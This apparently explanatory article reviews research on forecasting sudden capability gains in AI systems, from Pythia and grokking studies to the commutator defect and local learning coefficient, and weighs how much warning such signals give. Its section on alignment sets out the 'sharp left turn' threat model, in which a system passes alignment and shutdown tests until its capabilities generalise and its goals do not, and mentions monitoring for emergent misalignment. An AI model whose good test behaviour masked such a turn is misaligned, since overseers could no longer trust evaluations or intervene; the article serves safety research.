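# Early warning signs of sudden capability gains in AI systems

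## What is a capability transition, and what would count as a warning?

A capability transition is a rise from near-failure to competence at a task. It can happen during training, when a neural network fails almost completely for a long time and then becomes competent over a short stretch. It can also happen with scale, when a larger model succeeds where a smaller one of the same design fails. Researchers have been looking for quantities that change before the rise, so that developers could anticipate new abilities, especially dangerous ones. Most of their experiments use small models, which limits what can be learned from them about the largest systems.

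Pythia, a family of openly released language models, provides a clear case because its makers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from many points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with ten seeds at each size. A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights, so runs with different seeds differ only by chance. The researchers gave each model a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), then the same string again without its last token, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top guess was the missing token.

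In each successful run, the probability on the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Apart from the earliest ones, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than one per cent of training. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million made the jump, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models made it earlier on average, but the timing varied a good deal between seeds at the same model size.

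A sudden gain in one skill can easily be hidden in a language model's overall loss, which falls smoothly through training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to nearly zero, the average falls by only about 0.0005. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on a given day.

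Baherwani and colleagues also examined what had changed inside the models. An attention head is a component that sets how much information each token receives from each of the tokens before it. Across the jump, some heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and formed recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the position to copy from. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. This evidence is limited because the skills are elementary and every model has fewer than a billion parameters. The models also began solving different examples of the same task at different points in training, so the timing of the transition depends somewhat on the test.

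### Training steps and model sizes

The Pythia jump happened during one training run. Transitions also appear between smaller and larger models, which is where many people first noticed them in language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition for the full model of 175 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues point out that every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 1%, and the version with 13 billion scored 8%. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher stayed below 30% at all sizes under 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion.

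Over the same range of sizes, the loss followed a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation (compute) used to train it. The curve is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Developers can use such a curve to predict a planned model's loss before training it, but not to predict whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

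"Abrupt" has a looser meaning here than it does for Pythia. The last two points on the addition curve differ in model size by more than a factor of thirteen, so we can't tell whether the ability would have appeared gradually at sizes in between. Some of the abruptness may also come from the choice of metric, which is a separate dispute.

A signal that works across training steps may not work across model sizes, and vice versa. Within a run, each checkpoint develops from the one before, so a partly formed mechanism at step 10,000 is evidence about step 12,000 of the same run. A larger model starts from new random weights, so it doesn't inherit the partly formed mechanisms of a smaller one. A curve fitted across sizes may predict that a model of a given size will end up with an ability, but not the step at which the ability will appear.

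Whether a gain looks sudden can also depend on chance in training, which developers usually can't see because they train one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As size increased, the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. Someone who had trained a single model at each size could have seen a sudden jump or a gentle slope, depending on the seed. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict how likely an ability is at each size, but there may be no particular size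 at which it appears.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which performance on a hard task stays at chance until the model's loss falls below a critical value, and then improves steadily. If this held exactly, models of every size would start improving at the same loss, which would tie the axes together. But this is hard to reconcile with the Pythia result unless the loss curves of those ten seeds differ by as much as the timing of the skill does.

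### What a warning has to state

A useful warning has to state in advance which ability is coming, when, and how sure the forecaster is of the date. "Something new may appear soon" is not a useful warning, because it is true of nearly every large training run.

It is hard to name the ability in advance. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), researchers seem to have discovered that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples only after they had trained it. Several months after its broad public release, they found that it could also reason step by step. A warning tied to a particular test would have missed both abilities, because nobody had written tests for them.

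The date may be a training step, an amount of compute, a model size or a day on the calendar. Setting it also requires a fixed criterion for the event. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, first defined the event as the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score. That definition failed on one late outlier, and a run's maximum isn't known until the run is over. Howe replaced it with an absolute threshold.

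A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving an interval instead of a single date and stating how often such intervals should contain the transition. Others can check that rate against new runs. If it is 90%, the transition should fall inside the interval in about nine out of ten runs.

A signal's timing determines whether it can support a statement of this kind. A leading indicator changes before the transition, a coincident signal changes during it, and a retrospective signal can be recognised only afterwards. The transplant experiment on Pythia is retrospective. It helps explain the jump, but the researchers could not have used it to predict the jump because they needed the later checkpoint to know which attention patterns to transplant.

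Lead time is the gap between alarm and event:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{transition}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

A positive lead time means that the alarm came first. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports lead times for an alarm meant to catch models that turn broadly harmful during further training. The median was zero steps. Of 24 alarms, 16 came at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the danger line, 4 came before it and 4 after. Such a coincident signal may still be useful for stopping a run that has gone wrong, but it leaves no time to prepare.

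A rule can score well on accuracy without giving early warning. In one of Howe's experiments, two rules were equally good at ranking 30 training runs by when their ability would appear. The rule based on a component inside the model had a median lead of 975 steps. The one based on the loss had a median lead of 50, which means it was mostly detecting the transition as it happened. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in monitors that check a language model's output for the point where it falls into a repetitive loop. A rule based only on response length separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but it fired at the very end, when the loop had already used up the space allowed.

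An evaluation has to count errors as well as lead time, because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run would precede every transition. A miss is a transition with no alarm before it, even if one sounds afterward. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a transition in which the alarm sounds anyway, so measuring it requires runs in which the ability never appears. In some of these runs, the ability would have appeared with more training, so an alarm is not exactly wrong. In others, the network has settled on a structure that rules the ability out. Howe also built runs in which the ability could not form, for instance by removing from the training data everything that would reward it.

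De Negri and colleagues add two precautions. Evaluators should set the alarm's threshold before the test, at a false-alarm rate acceptable to the user, and keep it fixed. They should also compare the result with alarms that go off at random, because some of those will precede the event by luck.

Whether an alarm counts as false can still depend on the scoring method. Evaluators who scored the misalignment monitor checkpoint by checkpoint counted five false alarms, all in runs that later crossed the danger line. If they had scored it run by run, those alarms would have counted as early warnings.

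### Why alignment researchers want warnings

Addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues note that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, in a large model after developers had found no trace of them in smaller ones. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have a more specific fear, which Nate Soares named the "sharp left turn" in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that an AI system will at some point begin to work well far outside the conditions of its training, well enough to master fields like physics and bioengineering, but that the training that made it obedient and harmless will not carry over. He argues that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and so lead to general competence, while nothing comparable pushes systems' goals towards the ones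 people want.

On Soares's view, scores on alignment tests give no advance warning of the turn, because he expects them to improve beforehand and create a false sense of security. He imagines a company whose systems accept shutdown, answer moral questions well and pass every test until the turn happens. He adds in a footnote that people have already seen most of the evidence that could give advance warning, and that those who are sceptical now will probably stay so until it is too late. He anticipates the objection that his view is unfalsifiable, and writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of capability without such a turn, though he cannot say in advance which thresholds.

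*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into three claims: capabilities will generalise to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and people will be unable to intervene. In this version, the generalisation could be either an abrupt phase transition or continuous. People may be unable to intervene because they don't notice the transition, whether because it is too fast or because nobody is paying attention, or because they notice but fail to make progress on alignment in time. An alarm directly addresses the failure to notice. It helps with the second problem only if it comes early enough for people to act, such as by stopping the run. It would not show whether the model will be safe after the transition.

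One mechanism that Vika and colleagues propose for an abrupt change leaves some room for a warning. A system may improve steadily at many skills while one missing skill holds them all back. When the system gains that skill, the others become effective together. Evaluators can measure the other skills before this happens, and the missing skill is the one to watch.

Other people expect progress to be gradual and visible. Soares describes a common version of this view, which holds that before a small team has an AI that threatens the world, some larger actor, such as a state, will have a somewhat worse one, and this will keep any single system from taking control of the future. He replies that humans broke sharply from the evolutionary trend of all other species. Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress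 around the development of AGI* also offers a counterargument, which is that evolution does not appear to have been optimising for the things humans excel at. A sudden human lead in those things is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when AI developers optimise for the abilities they want. If these critics are right, ordinary testing of each new model will provide most of the warning needed, because a weaker form of each ability will appear first.

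The two expectations are less opposed than they look. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that an underlying skill can rise gradually while what people care about, such as whether a system can outwit them, changes quickly once the skill passes a threshold. The Pythia experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that a narrow skill can appear abruptly in a small model, not that a system can leap ahead in physics and bioengineering simultaneously. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* warns that if the first such leap came only near human-level ability, researchers would have had no chance to study failures like deception in weaker systems.

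### Four families of signal

Candidate leading indicators fall into four families. Progress measures are continuous quantities that track a model's progress toward an ability while its test score stays flat, as in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises to new data. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights (roughly, how freely the weights can shift without raising the loss), and researchers interpret it as the complexity of the model's solution. Circuit monitoring means looking for parts of a mechanism before the whole mechanism works. For example, researchers can look for previous-token heads, which are needed to build induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated pattern. Extrapolation is the only family that works mainly across model sizes, and it means fitting a curve to smaller models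 to predict what a larger one should be able to do.

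## Can progress be measured while test performance stands still?

Progress can be measured while test performance stands still, at least in small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines a progress measure as a number that depends only on the current state of training, such as the model's weights, and that can be used to predict how long the model will take to succeed. The second condition is harder to meet, and an early warning depends on it.

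### Sparse parity

Barak and colleagues studied a puzzle called sparse parity. A neural network receives a row of numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of the numbers in a few of the positions. The network is trained on examples with their answers, but the examples don't identify those positions. If three positions out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

A learner that has found some of the right positions scores no better than one that has found none. Suppose that positions 2, 5 and 7 matter, and that a learner has found 2 and 5. It answers $x_2x_5$, while the right answer is $x_2x_5x_7$. The two agree whenever $x_7$ is +1, which is half the time, so the learner scores 50%, as a coin would. Adding a wrong position doesn't help, because $x_2x_5x_9$ is right only when $x_7$ and $x_9$ are equal, which is also half the time. In general, for a true set $S$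 and a guessed set $S'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i\in S}x_i\prod_{i\in S'}x_i\right]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S'=S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An average of 0 means the guess is right half the time, and an average of 1 means it is always right. The average is never between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't show how close the learner is to the solution.

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of small network on problems with 10 to 30 inputs, of which only two to four affected the answer. In every setting, there was a learning rate (the size of each training step) at which at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy. For almost all the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Two kinds had no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the problem. The researchers also proved that, for an idealised network and a problem with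 three or more relevant inputs, the error stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time needed to succeed, and that the remaining fraction of that time shrinks as the total number of inputs grows.

Two findings suggest that something useful builds up in the network from the start of training. If the network were searching at random until it succeeded, some runs would succeed almost at once, but in a million runs none finished much earlier than the typical one. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

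Barak and colleagues traced it to the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the weights. Their simplest case is a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. All its weights start at 1. If $y$ is the right answer, training changes weight $i$, on average over all inputs, in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\Big(\sum_j x_j\ge 0\Big)\right]$$

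where the last factor is 1 when the inputs add up to zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ matters, $x_i$ is already a factor of $y$, and multiplying by it again cancels it. If position $i$ doesn't matter, multiplying makes the product longer. Shorter products have larger averages here. With five inputs, two of which matter, the formula gives +3/16 for each relevant weight and −1/16 for each irrelevant one. The relevant weights therefore start to pull ahead at the first update, long before a network could answer correctly.

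The difference in size between the two averages is called the Fourier gap because the averages are Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly a function correlates with each possible product of its inputs. The gap shrinks quickly as the puzzle gets harder. With $n$ inputs and $k$ relevant positions, it is roughly proportional to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and finding the positions from it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. In a small batch, noise hides the gap almost completely, so training has to accumulate the signal over many batches.

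Barak and colleagues computed the gap throughout training in ten runs with a single neuron whose output follows a sine wave. The gap was positive at the start and grew, although their theory doesn't explain the growth. For other networks they tracked a cruder quantity, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau and followed a different course in networks trained on noise.

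Neither quantity would make a good warning sign by itself. Computing the Fourier gap requires knowing which positions matter, and anyone who knows that has already solved the puzzle. Weight movement can be measured without that knowledge, but measuring it doesn't reveal what the network is learning.

### Grokking on modular addition

In most of these parity experiments, the network was trained on new examples at every step, so its training error and test error stayed flat together. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of examples instead, the training error fell long before the test error. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

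Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 plus 7 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with a prime number $P$ in place of 12, then worked out what the trained network was computing.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It first represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. It does the same for $b$. It then combines them with a trigonometric identity:

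$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by adding up waves at a handful of frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{P}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the best wrong one, which would score 0.998 with $P=97$. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at other frequencies, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure as composing rotations in the plane.

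Nanda and colleagues define "key frequencies" as the frequencies that the finished network uses, and they built two progress measures from them. Both measures start by breaking the outputs of a checkpoint from earlier in training into waves.

To compute restricted loss, the researchers delete every wave that is not at a key frequency, which shows how well the network would do using only the trigonometric method. To compute excluded loss, they delete only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training examples, which shows how well the network would do without the method, using answers it has memorised. Restricted loss falls as the method develops, while excluded loss rises because the network comes to depend on the deleted frequencies.

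Together with the ordinary losses, the two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network develops the trigonometric method in the middle phase, while the test loss barely changes. The memorised material still interferes with the right answer on examples the network hasn't seen. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, eventually removes that material, and the test loss drops. The sudden jump in the test score therefore comes near the end of a gradual process.

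Both measures change before the test loss does, but Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict grokking the first time, because they took the key frequencies from the finished network. Someone who already knew how networks solve modular addition could watch a new run for a few frequencies growing stronger than the rest. Researchers would not know what specifically to look for if nobody had worked out how networks perform the ability.

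### Signals that need no decoded algorithm

Other signals require little or no access to the network's internals. The simplest uses only the loss curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo and colleagues reported that runs that later grok tend to show characteristic oscillations in their loss during the first epochs (passes through the training data). They used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of the slow oscillations. They wanted to save computation when choosing training settings, so the signal predicts whether a run will grok, but not when.

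A second approach examines the loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Measures of this kind include the local learning coefficient and the commutator defect. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes the commutator defect as a practical early warning of grokking.

The commutator defect measures how much difference it makes to swap two training updates. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $A$ and $B$ two batches of training examples, $g_A$ and $g_B$ their gradients, and $\eta$ the step size. Updating on $A$ and then on $B$ gives

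$$\theta_{AB}=\theta-\eta g_A(\theta)-\eta g_B\big(\theta-\eta g_A(\theta)\big)$$

and updating in the other order gives $\theta_{BA}$. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two updates:

$$\mathcal{D}=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

If the slope of the landscape is the same everywhere nearby, the order of the two updates makes no difference and the defect is zero. If the landscape is curved, the first update changes the slope used for the second. Xu compares this to walking on a sphere, where going east and then north leads to a different place from going north and then east.

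The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. For small steps, its numerator is proportional to gradient size and its denominator to the square of gradient size, so halving both gradients doubles the defect if curvature stays the same. Gradients tend to shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so part of a rise in the defect may reflect memorisation.

Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level (the median of the first three measurements). Each estimate requires four gradient computations, and Xu takes the median of five estimates every 100 to 500 training steps. If the batches are the same size as in training, measuring the defect adds roughly 4% to 20% to the number of gradient computations in training.

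Xu tested the alarm on three kinds of task. The first is arithmetic modulo 97, described in a companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026). The second is SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the third, which Xu calls Dyck, a network counts the open brackets at each position in a string. The largest network has about 1.5 million parameters.

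| Task | Runs that grokked | Alarm before grokking | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, main learning rate | 12 | 12 | 600 to 1,600 |
| SCAN, five learning rates | 12 of 13 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Dyck, six learning rates | 15 of 16 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |

The alarm missed one SCAN run, at the highest learning rate. It probably missed many more in a wider set of modular arithmetic runs, where Xu varied the learning rate by a factor of more than 300. Models grokked four operations at all six rates, which makes 72 runs if every seed succeeded, but only 43 had a detectable alarm that Xu could use to fit lead times. At the highest rates, the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the alarm's minimum of 20, and grokking came so early that any alarm coincided with it.

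Xu also intervened in training to see whether the defect helps cause grokking. In modular arithmetic, Xu restricted each update to the 16 directions in which the weights of an ordinary run had moved most. None of the 12 runs then grokked. However, restricting training to 16 random directions had the same effect, so this mostly shows that 16 directions are too few for a network with 290,000 weights to learn. Partial restriction gave better evidence. When Xu removed three quarters of the movement outside the directions taken from the ordinary run, grokking came 600 to 800 steps late, while partial restriction to random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps.

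To push the defect up in modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly shifted the weights along the commutator direction by 50 to 500 times the size of a normal update, but the networks still grokked at the usual time. On Dyck, a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a large push stopped grokking altogether, while mild noise brought grokking forward to about step 8,500. Xu reports the SCAN speedup as a 32% gain over the fastest ordinary run, but ordinary runs took about 9,500 to 17,500 steps, so the gain over the fastest is about 11%.

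The defect may therefore contribute to grokking on some tasks, but in modular arithmetic it looks more like a symptom. It can still be a useful warning sign if little else produces it.

### False alarms in runs that never grok

Xu tested six arithmetic operations, and the networks trained on two of them, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, never grokked. In those runs the defect still rose to 30–50 times its early level, well past the tenfold threshold. It accelerated similarly when Xu trained networks on the other four operations without weight decay, although these networks generally failed to generalise. Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

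If every run that never groks also crosses the alarm's threshold, the false-alarm rate is 100%, and the alarm shows only that training has passed its opening stage.

A higher threshold might help. In the comparison between operations, no run that failed to grok exceeded 47 times its early level, and every run that grokked eventually exceeded 500 times. A threshold of 100 times would have separated the two groups. But anyone setting it now would already know the results, and it would give a later warning. It might also fail on the runs without weight decay. Xu notes that the two groups follow overlapping paths early in training and can be told apart only in hindsight.

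The paper on SCAN and Dyck reports "0 false positives" among six control runs without weight decay. Xu counted the controls that grokked, not the controls that set off the alarm, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate.

Xu's work on modular arithmetic includes another signal that separated the runs better. It measures how far the second strongest direction of movement stands out from the third over the last ten changes to the attention weights. This gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs that had weight decay. It shrank in only one of the 12 runs without it, and that run grokked too, at step 41,700. Because the two groups differed in weight decay, the signal may detect weight decay instead of approaching generalisation. The two operations that fail to grok even with weight decay would make a better test.

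The timing of a signal can also differ between tasks. During training, Xu measured how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on modular arithmetic and Dyck, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after grokking. Someone who had learned from the first two tasks to watch for a fall would have missed the transition on SCAN.

### Why an early alarm may not give a date

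Xu's longest lead times occur because grokking comes late in slow runs, while the alarm comes early in fast and slow runs alike. Across the 11 SCAN runs with an alarm, it came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In the slowest run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000, so 97% of the run was still to come when the alarm sounded.

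Two of these runs differed only in their seed. The alarm sounded at step 1,500 in both, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On Dyck, at one learning rate, the alarm sounded at step 200 for all three seeds, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Measurements were 100 steps apart, so step 200 falls within the three measurements that set the alarm's baseline, and the alarm could hardly have sounded earlier. At a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok.

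Xu fits a power law to the SCAN lead times:

$$\text{lead}=0.149\times t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.18}$$

Here $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks. The fit looks excellent, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 would be perfect). For a run that groks at step 10,000, the law predicts a lead of about 7,800 steps, which is plausible. But a lead can't be longer than the run that precedes grokking, and the law predicts leads that are too long for runs that grok after about step 39,000. The slowest run in Xu's data grokked at step 115,000, with an observed lead of 112,000 steps. The law predicts a lead of about 139,600 steps for that run, which would put the alarm some 24,600 steps before training began.

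The law for Dyck, $0.239\times t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.132}$, has the same problem. It gives a lead of about 70,600 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000. Any such law with an exponent above 1 must eventually give a lead longer than the time to grokking, because the lead grows faster than that time. These laws therefore can't support forecasts for much longer training.

Xu treats the exponents above 1 as good news, since they mean that slower runs get proportionally more warning. An alarm that carried no information about timing would produce the same pattern. Suppose that it always sounded at a fixed step $c$. The lead would be $t_{\text{grok}}-c$, and its slope on the logarithmic scale used for such fits would be

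$$\frac{d\log(t_{\text{grok}}-c)}{d\log t_{\text{grok}}}=\frac{t_{\text{grok}}}{t_{\text{grok}}-c}$$

This slope is always greater than 1. With $c$ at 1,500, it is 2 for a run that groks at step 3,000 and about 1.1 for one that groks at step 15,000. A fit across such runs would give an exponent above 1 and a high $R^2$, because the lead is mostly the grokking time minus a small number.

A forecaster would also have to use the law in reverse, to estimate the grokking time from the time of the alarm. For an alarm at step 1,500, the SCAN law gives two possible grokking times, about step 4,700 and about step 29,000. It gives none for an alarm later than about step 2,400, although the slowest run had its alarm at step 3,000.

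The length of the lead also depends on how the evaluator defines grokking. Xu required 98% test accuracy in three consecutive evaluations for most of the SCAN and Dyck analysis. One Dyck run at a high learning rate first reached 98% at step 900, then fluctuated and met the full requirement only at step 11,900. The alarm sounded at step 900, so the lead was 11,000 steps under Xu's definition but zero if reaching 98% once counts as grokking.

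In modular arithmetic, grokking doesn't occur at a consistent defect height, so the height doesn't predict the timing any better than the moment the defect crosses a threshold. The peak ranged from about 20 at high learning rates to about 10,000 at low ones, so an observer who sees the defect reach 1,000 can't tell how much further it will rise.

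## Does the local learning coefficient change before behaviour does?

In the small models where researchers have tracked it, the local learning coefficient (LLC) mostly changes at the same time as behaviour. In a few cases it changed somewhat earlier, but they noticed this only after training had ended. The LLC is still attractive as a possible warning sign because, unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, it doesn't depend on knowing how the ability works inside the network. Estimating it requires only the network's weights, its loss function and some data.

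### Room around a solution

Suppose that a network's weights are at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to them lowers it. Now let the loss rise by up to a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within the tolerance. This volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent that sets how fast:

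$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and in some cases the exact formula also includes a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the measure from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

In a network with a single weight $x$ and loss $x^2$, the weights within the tolerance $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing the tolerance 16-fold, from 0.0016 to 0.0001, shortens the interval 4-fold, from 0.08 to 0.02. Since 4 is $16^{1/2}$, the exponent is 1/2, and this is the coefficient. If the loss is $x^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the same reduction shortens the interval 2-fold, from 0.4 to 0.2. Since 2 is $16^{1/4}$, the coefficient is 1/4. A lower LLC means that the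 set of weights within the tolerance shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, and researchers call such a landscape more degenerate.

The LLC differs from curvature. A loss of $100x^2$ has a much narrower valley than $x^2$, but both valleys shrink 4-fold in the example, so both have a coefficient of 1/2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of the weights' contributions, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. A network with a million weights would have an LLC of 500,000 if the loss rose quadratically in every direction, and 250,000 if half the weights had no effect on the loss. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that the solution uses, so researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

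### Estimating the coefficient

Measuring a volume directly is hopeless in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample it. They start at the weights of interest, $w^*$, and let them wander. At each step, the sampler moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

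$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\overline{L(w)}-L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\log n$. If a large region of nearby weights has low loss, the wandering weights rarely reach a high loss, so the estimate is small.

The formula gives the right answers for the single weight if we ignore the pull. With a loss of $x^2$, the sampler visits each $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta x^2}$, so the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/2. With $x^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4.

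The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe three ways it can fail. The estimate diverges if the downhill moves are too large, and it never settles if the steps are too small. If the pull is too weak, the weights move away to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail earlier. Hoogland and colleagues searched for good settings on the final checkpoint and then checked them on some earlier ones, but someone monitoring a run in progress wouldn't have a final checkpoint.

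Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image-recognition network, the true values are unknown, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates only between models trained under similar conditions. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate. An alarm threshold set on one training setup may therefore be wrong for another.

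The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, but a network's weights are usually still moving toward lower loss in mid-training. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by pulling the sampler strongly enough toward the current weights, but they consider why this works an open problem.

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. For their main language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 sampling steps at each checkpoint (20 chains of 200). The training run was 50,000 steps with batches of the same size, so a single estimate took about 8% as much compute as training the model. Estimates for all the checkpoints took around 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for training. On repeat runs they used fewer chains, which cut the time to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 for training. In a longer training run, each estimate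 would take a smaller share of the compute if the same number of sampling steps still gave a reliable answer.

### Why theory predicts sudden changes

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as it sees more examples. The total probability near a solution depends on how well the solution fits the data and on how much room there is around it. Watanabe's free energy formula combines the two. For a solution with loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$, after $n$ examples, its leading terms are

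$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

The probability near a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the solution with the lowest free energy $F$ is the most probable. With few examples, this can be a simple solution despite its higher loss. The term $nL$ grows faster than $\log n$, so a better-fitting solution eventually becomes more probable, even if it is much more complex.

Suppose that a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 20. It wins once

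$$0.01\,n>20\log n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{n}{\log n}>2{,}000$$

which happens at about 20,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, the simple solution's free energy is lower by 84, so it holds practically all the probability. At 40,000, the complex solution's is lower by 188. Near the crossover, the difference changes by about 0.009 with each example, so the complex solution's share rises from 1% to 99% over only about 1,000 examples. (This leaves out the smaller terms in the formula and random variation in the data.) The learner switches abruptly although nothing in the data has changed abruptly.

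This argument explains why transitions might be sudden, but it gives no reason to expect the LLC to change beforehand. Each solution has its own loss and LLC, so both change when the learner switches solutions. Until then, an LLC measured around the simple solution gives no information about the complex one. To calculate the crossover in advance, a forecaster would need to know the loss and LLC of a solution the learner hasn't yet adopted.

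The argument also may not apply to gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. A Bayesian learner compares all regions of the weight space at once, but gradient descent moves a single set of weights in small steps. It can stay near a poor solution long after a Bayesian learner would have switched to a better one, or never find the better one.

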